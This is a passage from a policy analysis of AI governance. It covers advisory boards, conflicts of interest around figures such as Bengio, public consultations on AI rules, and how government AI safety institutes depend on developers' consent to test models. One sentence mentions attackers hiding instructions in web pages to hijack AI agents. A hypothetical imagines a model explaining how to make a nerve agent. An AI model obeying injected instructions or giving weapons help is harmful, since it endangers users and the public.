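The Act also allows some members to be openly partial. An agency can appoint someone as a representative, who speaks for an industry or another group, or as a temporary government employee, who must give independent advice and follow conflict-of-interest rules. An executive who sits as a representative may defend the company's interests, but this arrangement only works if the other affected groups have representatives too.

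NIST's general advisory committee, to which NIST has reported on CAISI's plans, does follow the Act. By law, most of its members must come from American industry, but its meetings are open, so its advice is easier to examine than that of AISI's board.

### The European and Canadian bodies

The EU's AI Act sets up two bodies, one for independent experts and one for interest groups. The European Commission selects up to 60 experts for the scientific panel based on their knowledge, and they must be independent of any provider of AI systems or models. Each member must also make a public declaration of interests. The independence rule would clearly exclude ten of the 13 executives on the Homeland Security board.

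The panel can also send the AI Office a formal warning, called a qualified alert, if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across Europe. The Commission can then investigate the model but doesn't have to, so the panel's role is still advisory. Even so, the Commission would find a formal warning harder to ignore than a remark at a meeting.

Interest groups sit in the advisory forum, whose members must, under the Act, include industry, start-ups, small businesses, civil society and academia. Membership must be balanced between commercial and non-commercial interests and, among the commercial members, between small firms and larger ones. The EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity have permanent seats, as do three standards organisations. These rules are much more specific than the American phrase "fairly balanced", so it should be easier to show that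 the Commission has broken them. It is unclear how many of the forum's seats the Commission has filled. If the forum is empty, the experts have a formal route to the AI Office but the interest groups do not.

Canada's government created its Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group in early 2025 to advise on the risks of AI and on research at its AI safety institute. Bengio chairs the group. The Government of Canada's *Question Period Note* says the institute works with companies, academics and civil society, and does research with three national AI institutes. One of them is Mila in Montreal, which Bengio founded. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a small research community, which makes it more important to know how the group handles them.

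### The Alignment Project

Britain has the best-documented overlap. In July 2025 AISI launched the Alignment Project, a fund for outside research on making AI systems behave as people intend. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* listed the fund's partners as the Canadian institute, Amazon, Anthropic and "civil society". Apart from governments and companies, the founding backers were a Canadian research organisation, two philanthropic bodies and the Safe AI Fund, which invests in start-ups. Many readers would expect "civil society" to mean unions or charities that work with the public.

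By February 2026 the fund had £27 million, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI had provided £5.6 million, or about a fifth. Four of the 16 backers develop or host leading models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Their support alone is not evidence of capture. The support would matter more if backers could steer the money away from awkward subjects, but no public evidence shows that they can.

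The AI Security Institute says that seven expert advisers "will guide the direction and research focus" of the project. Five are professors, one runs a safety research non-profit, and one, listed as still to be confirmed, is a visiting scientist at Google DeepMind. Two of the seven specialise in human thought and behaviour. The professors include Bengio and Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, who joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and has chaired its safety committee. The institute lists Kolter's university post but not his role at OpenAI, one of the project's largest backers.

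Bengio leads one of the 60 projects the fund chose, at LawZero, a non-profit he founded. LawZero is building what it calls Scientist AI, a system that would propose explanations, check them and keep its reasoning open to inspection, without pursuing goals of its own. When AISI announced the award, it described LawZero as Bengio's organisation and featured the project first among three examples.

According to *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026), ministers received a written question about this in the House of Lords in October. They replied that LawZero would receive up to £697,756 over 21 months for staff and overheads, and that the money would go to the organisation, not to Bengio personally. They said the board "has no role in individual grant selection or funding decisions". The question also asked which interests the advisers had declared and whether any had stepped aside, but ministers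 did not address either point.

The grant looks fairly ordinary, at about 2.6% of the fund and roughly one and a half times the average award of £450,000. AISI also ran a real competition. It received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101, and had expert reviewers and a separate moderation board assess the full proposals. If the ministers' answer is right, Bengio's board gave advice and other people made the funding decisions.

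An adviser who never sees an application can still help an organisation win by influencing what the fund asks for. Kahl points out that the AI Security Institute (AISI) published the first call for applications on the day it announced the board, so the advisers could have affected it only if AISI had consulted them beforehand. *The Alignment Project*, the official grant notice, covered two questions: how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions, and how to design systems that don't attempt them. Nearly all alignment research fits one of those questions, so an adviser could have made more difference to the detailed research topics under them. Emails from before the launch would show whether anyone did.

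The government was more open about Clifford. Two weeks after MPs asked about his conflict of interest, McDonald sent them a list of the decisions Clifford had to avoid and cited the code of conduct for board members of public bodies. Clifford needed stricter rules than Bengio did because he had a deciding seat and a job at a company. Even so, a similar one-page letter about the Alignment Project's advisers would have answered the question from the Lords. As Kahl says, the lack of an answer doesn't show that AISI failed to collect declarations.

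### Bengio's other seats

Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and is the most cited researcher in the field. Governments naturally want his advice, and he now has a large number of official roles:

- He has held advisory posts with the Canadian government since 2019, and chairs the group that advises its AI institute.
- He sits on AISI's own advisory board as well as the Alignment Project's.
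- He chaired the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence that the British government commissioned after the Bletchley summit. His last documented term ended in March 2026.
- He is a member of the EU's scientific panel.
- He co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI.

As chair of the report, Bengio had power over its scope and over who wrote it, which is much closer to deciding than advising. The British government also paid for the report's staff through Mila, his institute. Kahl found that in April 2025 the government announced a £720,000 contract for Mila without competition, citing first the institute's "unique relationship" with Bengio. In *International Resource* (2025), the award notice for delivering the report, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology asked for an organisation that could "identify, source and recruit the experts needed to deliver the Report".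 It was practical for the writers to work for the chair's own institute. Officials assessed the conflict of interest, as procurement law requires, but a minister told the Lords that the law did not require them to publish the assessment.

In September 2026 LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would give it up to C$300 million to develop its new form of AI, more than 200 times the British grant. Nothing public suggests that Canada's advisory group on AI safety had any part in that decision, but its chair now also leads one of the largest recipients of the government's AI safety funding. The EU panel may face a more awkward question later, because its members must be independent of providers of AI systems, and LawZero would probably become a provider if it released its system in Europe, even free of charge.

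Kahl mainly argues that each institution checks only its own decision. A contract team looks at the contract, a grant panel looks at the applications, and nobody has to consider how one person's roles affect one another. He asks each institution to consider an expert's other roles where they bear on the job it is offering. He doesn't want a worldwide supervisor of experts, which would be unworkable.

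Even if every conflict of interest were perfectly managed, four governments or international bodies that consult the same person would receive fewer than four independent opinions. Kahl suggests that later appointments may partly copy earlier ones, since the British announcement of Bengio's role on the report cited his place on a UN advisory board. He admits that the public record doesn't show whether this happened or several institutions separately chose the best candidate. Haas's account of expert networks would predict repeated appointments of the same person in either case.

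Bengio's seats are much better evidence of the AI safety research community's influence than of the AI companies' influence. He has supported stricter rules that many of those companies opposed, including California's SB 1047.

### The UN scientific panel

The UN, by contrast, chose the members of its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI through an open call. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, and the United Nations' *FAQ* says that the Secretary-General recommended 40 of them to the General Assembly, which appointed them in February 2026. *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* says that they serve three-year terms and that three UN bodies reviewed the candidates. No country may have more than two members, and the panel has 19 women and 21 men.

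According to the biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members*, 27 of the 40 members have their main post at a university or academic research institute and seven at companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and the Russian bank Sberbank. Three work for state-backed laboratories or programmes, one in journalism and one at a health non-profit. The last is a Chinese AI specialist whose biography names no employer. Companies have about 18% of the seats, compared with 59% on the Homeland Security board. At least three of the academics have also founded or co-founded firms, and counting them as company members would raise the company share to a quarter.

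Industry is a minority on the panel, but the general public is hardly present either. Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's rights online, and Maria Ressa, the journalist who co-chairs the panel with Bengio, probably come closest to speaking for people who use AI but don't build it. The General Assembly's vote gives the members some authorisation from governments, including many that have no AI institute. But they serve in a personal capacity, so they are not supposed to speak for their countries or employers.

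The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed separating interests from expertise more strictly, with separate advisory councils for industry and civil society and a limit of three experts with industry ties in each working group. The panel that governments created has company scientists as full members and no standing council for civil society, though it may consult outsiders informally.

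The panel's members decide what goes into its annual assessment. According to the UN's official account, neither the secretariat nor anyone else at the UN has to approve the findings. This gives the panel more freedom than the UN's climate panel, whose summaries governments approve line by line. The panel does not regulate anything, and governments decide how to respond to its assessment.

The UN panel's rules on conflicts of interest are less settled. Kahl praises the UN for assessing candidates' interests before nominating them and agreeing on recusals where necessary. But the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains that governments could not agree on detailed principles and passed a vague founding resolution. Assemblies of member states set the conflict rules for the equivalent bodies on climate and biodiversity. Concerns about conflicts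 also extended beyond companies. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Ukraine raised a possible conflict involving an expert Russia had nominated.

After the panel's preliminary report came out in July, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the UN had not published members' individual declarations. The report named its funders: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic fund built on technology wealth. It did not list the amount or conditions of each contribution. One of these critics, Dignum, had served on the earlier UN body that proposed the panel.

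Tucker and colleagues also objected that the report concentrated on frontier AI and catastrophic risk, which they said matched the research of some of the panel's most prominent members. The number of seats held by such researchers doesn't seem to explain this emphasis. Only a handful of the 40 members' biographies mention frontier AI or safety, and many more describe work on health, languages, education or the effects of existing systems. If the critics are right about the emphasis, either a few members had more influence than the rest, or the others found the evidence on catastrophic risk convincing. Records of the panel's discussions could show which, and Tucker and colleagues ask for them to be published.

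In September the journalist Nafeez Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it was assessing. The UN acknowledged "conflicts", but from that word alone readers can't tell whether officials had known about these ties since the original screening and were managing them, or had missed them. Published declarations would have made this clear before the article appeared.

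At least one such tie was already public. LawZero's first donors in 2025 included Jaan Tallinn, an early Anthropic investor, and Open Philanthropy, which had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Such donors might gain financially if the panel was lenient with the companies. But they have also spent heavily on warning people about AI, so a more likely effect is that the researchers they support share their view of which dangers to prioritize.

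Other scientific bodies differ in how much they disclose. Tucker and colleagues report that the European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of its experts' declarations of interests, the World Health Organization discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has a standing committee that reviews members' interests in confidence. The medicines agency's approach seems the best fit for AI, where so many experts have received money from a small group of companies and donors. This approach might discourage a few people from serving, but drug experts have similar ties to the companies whose products they assess, and the agency still finds people to advise it.

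## Consultation records: who is heard

Anyone can comment on a rule that an American agency proposes, whereas members of an advisory board need an invitation. Most agencies post the comments online, so there is a large public record of who tries to influence American AI policy. Other channels, such as workshops and ministers' meetings, are open only to some people, and governments publish less about them.

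### How notice-and-comment works

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency that wants to make a binding rule normally has to publish a draft and let people comment on it. *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026), a guide from Harvard's environmental and energy law programme, explains that the agency must consider the comments and respond to the significant ones when it issues the final rule. A court can strike down the rule if the agency ignored a serious objection. But the agency can reject a view that thousands of people hold if it gives a good enough reason, and one comment can change a rule by pointing out a mistake.

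Agencies can skip these steps for good cause, such as an emergency. GAO, the US Congress's spending watchdog, found in 2012 that agencies that skipped them often asked for comments after issuing the rule.

CAISI's guidelines are voluntary, so the legal duty to respond to comments generally doesn't apply to them. The centre chooses to ask for comments, and it can decide how much to say about how it used them. Someone who comments on a limit for power station emissions therefore has more legal protection than someone who comments on how CAISI should test AI models.

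Individuals and organisations also use the process differently. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes research that found a "huge gap" between them. Individuals tended to join mass campaigns whose comments contained little new information, while organised interests sent enormous submissions that seemed meant to prepare for a lawsuit.

### The evidence in comments on AI

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, November 2026) is the most detailed study of American comments on AI. It collected 13,698 comments from 40 dockets at 10 federal agencies and analysed 2,664 of them. A docket is the public file for one proposed rule or request for information. The study included only dockets that were strongly related to AI and had led to some government response, such as guidance or a report. Businesses were the largest group, with 709.

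The researchers counted citations to measure who supplies agencies with evidence. A language model extracted the citations from each comment, and the researchers checked its output against documents they had marked up by hand. They sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites. Because longer comments contain more citations, they compared the groups at equal comment length.

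| Who commented | Citations relative to business | Expected citations in a comment of typical length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Individuals | 0.62 | 2.5 |
| Businesses | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.67 | 6.7 |
| Government bodies | 2.15 | 8.6 |
| Civil society organisations | 2.32 | 9.3 |
| Universities | 2.40 | 9.6 |

Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate that businesses did. Civil society groups cited every kind of source at least twice as often as businesses did, and trade associations relied heavily on legal and government sources. Businesses mostly cited websites, a category that ranges from careful technical reports to company blogs.

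Self-citation was common in every kind of organisation, although the researchers had expected businesses to cite their own work more than others did, as food companies had done in an earlier study of public health consultations. Thirty-eight commenters accounted for 55% of it, including 13 civil society organisations and 10 businesses. Businesses stood out in that 64% of their own research papers they cited had not yet gone through peer review, compared with 39% for universities. Tran and colleagues treat this difference as a lead for further study.

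Tran and colleagues conclude that the comments alone offer little support for the theory of information capture. That conclusion seems too generous to industry, because Wagner's theory is largely about volume, and comparing comments of equal length leaves volume out. An agency still has to read everything that arrives, and businesses sent more of the analysed comments than any other group. A company can also explain how its own model works without citing anything, and that explanation may be the most valuable technical information the agency receives.

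The paper's title comes from the political scientist Roger Pielke. He distinguished advocates, who try to narrow a policymaker's choices, from honest brokers, who try to widen them. Tran and colleagues class civil society groups as honest brokers because these groups cite many kinds of sources. But a campaign group can cite twenty papers that all support its own position. The researchers did not record which policies a comment favoured or how it used its sources, so we can't tell from the study whether these groups were acting as brokers or advocates.

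### The comments that the study left out

Tran and colleagues removed 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, about three-quarters of all the comments they had gathered. Individuals wrote at least 8,327 of these, or 80%. Individuals' share could be higher, because the researchers did not know who wrote the other 2,125, most of which were about a paragraph long. They also removed files without readable text and copies from mass campaigns.

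Excluding short comments made sense for a study of citations, since they rarely contain any, but it left out most members of the public who commented. The figure of 0.62 describes only individuals who wrote at least two pages to a federal agency, many of whom were probably specialists or committed campaigners.

The paper prints two of the near-identical letters that the filter was designed to catch. One is from an artist in the animation industry and the other is from the owner of a small animation business. Both writers say they made a decent living "until recently" and object to AI companies using their work without consent or payment. The second letter added nothing new for the researchers, but it would have mattered as much as the first to an official who wanted to know how many people had lost work.

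Citing sources is also a habit people learn at university or in a policy job. An illustrator who describes losing clients to an image generator is giving first-hand evidence, but it counts as zero in a study of this kind. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that personal stories and moral arguments are evidence too.

*The need for trust*, a blog post by the AI company Imbue, covers the kind of comment that Tran and colleagues mostly removed. Imbue used a language model to examine about 1,200 comments that individuals sent to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a sister agency of NIST, when it asked how to make AI systems accountable. The comments were overwhelmingly negative. They mentioned lost jobs and copyright much more often than discrimination or uncontrollable systems, which Imbue contrasts with the priorities of many AI experts. The commenters were self-selected,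 and artists had organised on the issue, so the proportions can't be treated as poll results.

### Whether comments change decisions

Tran and colleagues measured the evidence that people supplied, and they say they don't know what regulators did with it. Many of the AI dockets haven't led to a rule, so there is often no final text to compare with the comments. Even where there is one, a match wouldn't prove that the comments influenced it, because the agency might have intended to write the same thing anyway.

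Researchers have had more material to study in other fields. According to Tran and colleagues, Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations of public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that officials acknowledge comments to protect a rule in court while keeping their freedom to decide.

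An agency can listen to a comment and cite it without changing its draft. The comment might support the draft, or it might have persuaded the agency not to weaken the draft under pressure from others. But given Love's finding, how often an official response names a company or charity is not a safe measure of its influence.

Other studies suggest that officials take notice of long and technical comments. Respondents to a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency regulators said they valued data and technical recommendations. *DOCKET* (2026), a study of how well language models reproduce public feedback on American rules, found that a comment's length, its topic and the agency receiving it were important signals of whether the agency would take it up. Tran and colleagues' two-page limit may therefore resemble how busy officials read. If so, agencies are also least likely to hear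 the people missing from the study.

The largest AI consultation in the United States was about President Trump's AI Action Plan. NITRD, a federal office that coordinates computing research, published 10,068 responses, which probably make up most of the comments that Tran and colleagues gathered. The plan gave CAISI several jobs, including testing frontier models for national security risks and evaluating Chinese models.

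*Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) compared the topics in these responses with those in the finished plan. Individuals wrote mostly about AI's effects on people's lives, while other groups were more concerned with how AI is developed. The plan mainly reflected the private sector's concerns about security, policy and development.

The government had announced its aims before anyone commented. In its request for responses, it said the plan would help sustain American dominance in AI and keep burdensome requirements from hampering private innovation. The result looks like a victory for companies, but they may only have agreed with a president who had already made up his mind. Either way, the thousands of individuals who wrote in had little visible effect.

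Officials could at least explain why they rejected individuals' comments. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, looked for such explanations in three countries. In the United States, NTIA asked in 2024 whether companies should be free to publish the weights of powerful models, the numbers needed to run or modify them. It received 326 comments, 74% of them from individuals. Officials had announced the consultation at Washington think tanks and asked 9 main questions with 52 sub-questions. Most respondents answered only some of them. In its report, NTIA noted that it had sought comments but did not show how they had affected its conclusions.

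Colombia published its final AI roadmap six days after its consultation closed, with the draft's structure and content largely intact. Australia did better. Its industry department, which now houses the Australian institute, received 510 submissions in 2023 and held roundtables and an online town hall. It then published a response that linked public concerns to planned measures, such as a temporary expert group on safeguards. Aaronson and Moreno still do not count any of the three governments as responsive, though this seems a little harsh on Australia.

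### Who comments on the American institute's work

NIST published a complete list of those who responded to one of its early requests for information. The request concerned the work that President Biden's 2023 executive order had given the agency, including guidelines for testing AI. Much of this work passed to the new AI safety institute. NIST lists 242 comments, most of which arrived around the February 2024 deadline.

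| Type of respondent | Comments | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Individuals, including 13 anonymous | 82 | 34% |
| Companies, including health providers | 68 | 28% |
| Trade associations and industry coalitions | 28 | 12% |
| Non-profits, think tanks, professional bodies and unions | 47 | 19% |
| Universities and academic groups | 13 | 5% |
| State and city governments | 2 | 1% |
| Unclear from the name | 2 | 1% |

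Companies and their associations sent about 40% of the comments, twice as many as the non-profits. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all took part. The only recognisable trade union was National Nurses United. A few organisations could be placed in a different category, but moving them wouldn't change the overall pattern.

The table's first row overstates how many ordinary people took part. The individuals include Finale Doshi-Velez, a computer scientist at Harvard, Cameron Kerry, a former acting commerce secretary, and Carson Ezell, a researcher who interviewed policy experts with Wei. Karla Ortiz, an artist who has sued makers of image generators, also commented. At least ten of the 47 non-profits and similar bodies, including the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute, belong to the AI safety community that Ahmed and colleagues studied. This community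 was well represented, but so were groups with quite different concerns, such as Greenpeace, Queer in AI and the Electronic Privacy Information Center.

CAISI held its own consultation in early 2026 on the security of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, such as booking travel or changing computer code. According to the notice in the Federal Register (2026), responses might inform the centre's evaluations, testing methods and guidelines. This gave outsiders a direct way to influence what CAISI tests. NIST (2026) invited "AI agent deployers, developers, and computer security researchers, among others". It did not mention the people agents act for, though they could also respond.

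More than 930 organisations and individuals responded, according to Cybersecurity Dive. But Wallsten and Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a guide from a technology policy think tank, count only "over 80 substantive comments". They list about 70 of the organisations and projects that submitted these comments, and around three-quarters are companies or groups that represent companies. The rest include universities, think tanks and the California Privacy Protection Agency, but no trade union, consumer organisation or civil rights group. Wallsten and Lam chose the filings they found noteworthy, so the other 850 or so responses might look very different.

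It makes sense for security companies to dominate a docket about computer security, because they know how attackers hide instructions in a web page to hijack an agent and most consumer groups don't. The risk of bias is greater on questions where the companies with the expertise also have a stake in the answer. Trade associations asked for voluntary and flexible guidance, and Cybersecurity Dive quotes the technology lobby group TechNet warning against "overly rigid or premature mandates". A bank customer whose agent has sent money to a thief might prefer binding requirements.

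Wallsten and Lam think capture is unlikely for now, because the companies that responded sell many different things and no single group is strong enough to dictate the result. They worry more about the standards themselves, because several companies are promoting their own ways of identifying agents, and whichever design NIST prefers could become the one every other firm has to use. A voluntary NIST standard can also become hard to avoid once courts, insurers and government buyers rely on it. ACT, an association of app developers, was the only respondent to warn directly that guidance built around the largest companies could shut out small ones.

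CAISI summarised the responses in May. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that agents pose new security threats and that these threats hinder adoption. Commenters wanted the government to offer practical guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards. The law did not require CAISI to publish a summary, and doing so lets commenters check whether CAISI understood them. But wide agreement among those who respond to a technical security request is weak evidence of what everyone else thinks.

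### A draft guideline and a listening session

The US institute's guidelines on the misuse of AI models make it easier to see what changed after a consultation. The institute published a first draft in July 2024 and a second in January 2025. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* says that more than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society had sent comments. The new draft added long appendices on cyber-attacks and on chemical and biological weapons, described how to evaluate models, and gave more attention to openly released models. It also put more emphasis on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people could already do without it.

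Groups with different aims claimed some credit for the changes. The AI Alliance, an industry-backed group that promotes open AI, said that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. In its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wanted strict rules for advanced AI, welcomed several changes that matched its earlier feedback. Both groups had reason to exaggerate their influence, but the treatment of open models and the added detail suggest that the institute read the comments it received.

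The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a digital rights group, pointed out that the second draft still did not help developers prevent bias or unlawful discrimination. The group accepted that one document couldn't cover every risk and was glad that the institute had stated the draft's limits more clearly. Commenters could improve the guidelines on misuse, but the institute had chosen that subject before consulting them.

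Some of the same people had already asked the institute to widen its scope. In September 2024 its leaders attended a listening session in Princeton, which the Institute for Advanced Study's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Listening Session with Academic and Civil Society Leaders* (2024) summarises. The listed participants came from 15 organisations, mostly universities and research bodies, including one in Senegal and one in South Africa. None of the organisations was an AI company or trade union. The National Fair Housing Alliance, which fights housing discrimination, probably had the closest contact with people affected by AI systems.

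They accepted that security risks could be very serious, but asked the institute to also study harms from AI already in use, such as biased language models or failures in systems that control the water supply. They wanted it to test how a model affects people in a real setting, since safety depends on more than the model. This would require anthropologists, linguists and other social scientists as well as engineers.

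The participants also suggested a shared system for reporting harms, with standard forms and a database that independent researchers could analyse. Another suggestion was to tell outside groups how developers had used the institute's test results in their next models. Some thought governments should consider offering civil society groups incentives to contribute. This seems useful, because a small charity has to take time from other work to respond to a consultation, while a company can treat it as part of an employee's job.

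The institute did act on some of the topics that participants in Princeton had raised. At the first meeting of the international network of institutes, in San Francisco that November, governments and funders announced more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, and the institutes presented a joint test that partly measured how well a model worked in several languages. But the Princeton session was meant to prepare for that meeting, so the organisers may well have chosen these topics beforehand.

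The institute did much less about the request to cover a wider range of risks. The guidelines it published four months later expanded on weapons and cyber-attacks. The presidential election then changed the institute's priorities more than the listening session had. In March 2025, after the new administration took over, NIST dropped fairness and safety from its agreement with consortium members.

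### The European code of practice

The EU AI Office ran a consultation with more direct legal consequences when it organised the drafting of a code of practice, which describes how developers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the AI Act. Signing is voluntary but gives developers a simpler way to show that they are obeying the law. The Act treats participants unequally, allowing the Office to invite developers to take part in drawing up the code, while civil society, academics and others "may support the process".

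Nearly 1,000 people and organisations joined the drafting process when it began in September 2024. They sent written comments and attended online meetings, while 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs wrote the text. Bengio, who also holds many other positions, chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk. The chairs published three drafts before the final version in July 2025.

Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained in April 2025 that the model developers had privileged access. According to their report, the chairs invited developers such as Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to separate workshops. Charities, publishers and small businesses mostly had to make their points in very large online meetings, where they could submit questions and vote for one another's. A European Commission spokesperson, quoted by Euronews, replied that all participants had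 had the same opportunity to engage through the same channels.

That reply is hard to reconcile with the AI Office's plan. Before drafting started, the Office had announced dedicated workshops for developers because the code would apply mainly to them, and had promised to share the minutes with the other participants. The Commission could have defended this arrangement more openly, because only a developer can explain whether a proposed test would work on its systems. But it isn't obvious why the chairs couldn't have held equally small meetings with the people the code was supposed to protect.

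One change in the drafts is consistent with the campaigners' complaint. The first draft would have required developers of the most powerful models to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination. By the third draft, this had moved to a list of risks they might consider. The final code requires every such developer to address four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other serious risks, but they have more freedom to decide what those are.

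The companies probably preferred the shorter list, but many AI safety researchers might have too, since it includes all their main concerns. Some of the chairs came from that field. The workshops alone therefore can't explain the change, and minutes linking it to a developer's request would be much stronger evidence of company influence. The companies also didn't get everything they wanted. The final code kept a role for independent outside evaluators, and Meta refused to sign it, saying it went beyond the Act.

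### British ministers' meetings

Britain has no general equivalent of the US notice-and-comment process for AISI's testing plans. The nearest regular record of outside contact is the list of ministers' meetings that departments publish every quarter. Each entry gives the date, the organisation and a few words about the purpose. A reader can see that a minister met OpenAI "to discuss AI", but not what either side asked for.

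These lists support the suspicion that companies get more of ministers' time. The Guardian reported in January 2026 that technology companies had met British ministers far more often than child safety groups had. The difference partly reflects the number of companies and the range of subjects they deal with, from data centres to online shopping. A meeting with ten charities also counts as one, so the totals don't measure how many people spoke or for how long.

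The official list of meetings doesn't record proposals, so the public learned about one in 2025 from journalists' sources. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, met Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, several times that spring. In August the Guardian reported that the two had discussed giving everyone in Britain the paid version of ChatGPT, which could have cost £2 billion. Kyle reportedly never took the idea seriously.

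The lists are even less useful for AISI, because they cover only ministers, special advisers and the most senior officials. An AISI researcher can talk to an Anthropic engineer every day without either appearing in them. Some of this contact is necessary for testing, and publishing every call would be pointless, but AISI could list its directors' meetings with companies, charities and unions, as departments already do for ministers.

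Civil society groups complained about unequal access from the beginning. In May 2023, a few weeks before he announced the Bletchley summit, Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. Just before the summit opened, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including the Trades Union Congress, wrote to him that the summit had marginalised the communities and workers AI would affect most. The government had held some discussions with civil society beforehand, and a few research and rights groups attended the first day. On the second day, Sunak met a smaller group of governments and companies to discuss testing, and AISI was central to what they agreed.

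### Canada's task force and public consultation

Canada consulted an invited group and the public at the same time. In September 2025 Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, appointed a task force of more than 20 people to advise on a new national strategy. They had 30 days to consult their own networks and send in ideas. During October, anyone else could answer an online questionnaire.

The task force included executives and investors, including some from the AI developer Cohere and the Royal Bank of Canada, as well as academics and the head of the First Nations Technology Council. Sam Ramadori of LawZero, Bengio's non-profit, advised on security. The task force appears to have had no trade union representative. Asking members to consult their networks collected informed opinions quickly, but it favoured people the members already knew.

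More than 11,000 people took part in Canada's month-long public consultation, over forty times as many as had commented on the American agency's assignments two years earlier. Canada has about an eighth of the population of the United States. Even so, well over 100 organisations and individuals signed an open letter rejecting the process. They objected to the short deadline, to questions that they thought assumed the benefits of AI, and to industry's weight on the task force. Some of them then organised their own "People's Consultation", which accepted contributions until the following spring.

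The government published a summary of the responses in February 2026. Officials sorted the many responses with language models from several companies, including Cohere, whose chief AI officer sat on the task force. This was much faster than reading everything by hand, and there is no sign that it distorted the summary, but the choice of tool can affect which comments officials notice. *DOCKET* found that no single group raises the full range of concerns about a proposed rule, and warned that a summary that always focuses on procedural points tells an agency only "what the median lawyer would have said".

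## What happens when testing depends on company consent

AISI and CAISI have no legal power to test a model before its release, so they need the developer's agreement. A government doesn't need a company's agreement to decide whom to consult, and Canada's made that decision itself.

### What the agreements cover

At the Bletchley summit in 2023, leading developers agreed to let governments test their new models before release, but the promise had no legal force. The following spring, a committee of MPs found that AISI had been unable to get some developers' models, Rowe reports in *MPs on AI*. WiredGov quotes the committee's chair, Greg Clark, asking the next government to name the companies that refused.

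Governments and companies have since signed several memorandums of understanding, which are written statements of what each side intends to do.

| Parties | Date | Main subjects | Is the text public? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US institute with OpenAI and with Anthropic | August 2024 | Access to major new models before and after release, joint research | Apparently only the announcement |
| UK government with Anthropic | February 2025 | AI in public services, continued work with AISI | Yes |
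| UK government with OpenAI | July 2025 | Investment, public services, sharing technical information with AISI | Yes |
| UK government with Google DeepMind | December 2025 | AI for science and public services, security | Yes |
| AISI with Google DeepMind | December 2025 | Joint safety research, shared models and data | Apparently only the announcement |

The three public British texts are not legally binding and give little detail about how AISI tests a model. They also don't make clear who can stop AISI from publishing a result. More detailed terms, such as a confidentiality agreement for a particular model, might do so, but neither country appears to have published any. Outsiders can't tell whether companies can only remove details useful to attackers or can veto a whole report, which would give them much more power.

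Outsiders also can't see exactly which models AISI has tested. In April 2026, the government said that AISI had tested more than 30 models and that its findings lead to "tangible changes" before release (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*). In January 2026, an MP or peer had asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI early access to their newest models, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. The minister replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on testing (Narayan, 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence*).

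In July the same minister told MPs that AISI had early access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). He did not list xAI or Meta, and two years after Clark's request, the public still does not know why. The companies may have refused, or AISI may not have asked them.

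### Why an institute might go easy on a developer

Suppose AISI finds, a week before a launch, that a model will explain how to make a nerve agent. The developer thinks its fix is good enough, but AISI's testers disagree. If AISI publishes a blunt warning, the company might send its next model only two days before release, or without the engineers who help set up the tests, or not at all. AISI would then have less to tell ministers, and some of its staff would lose the work they joined to do. A sensible manager at AISI would therefore have reason to prefer a milder warning, even if the company never made a threat.

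Developers also have reasons to keep sharing. They get free expert help finding flaws, and they can tell customers that a government has tested their product. A company that stopped cooperating right after a bad result would draw attention to that result, especially if its rivals were still taking part.

Drafts of test reports from before and after the developer saw them would be the best evidence of which pressure is stronger. Without those drafts, the main evidence is the institutes' published findings and what the companies did next.

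### Critical findings that the institutes published

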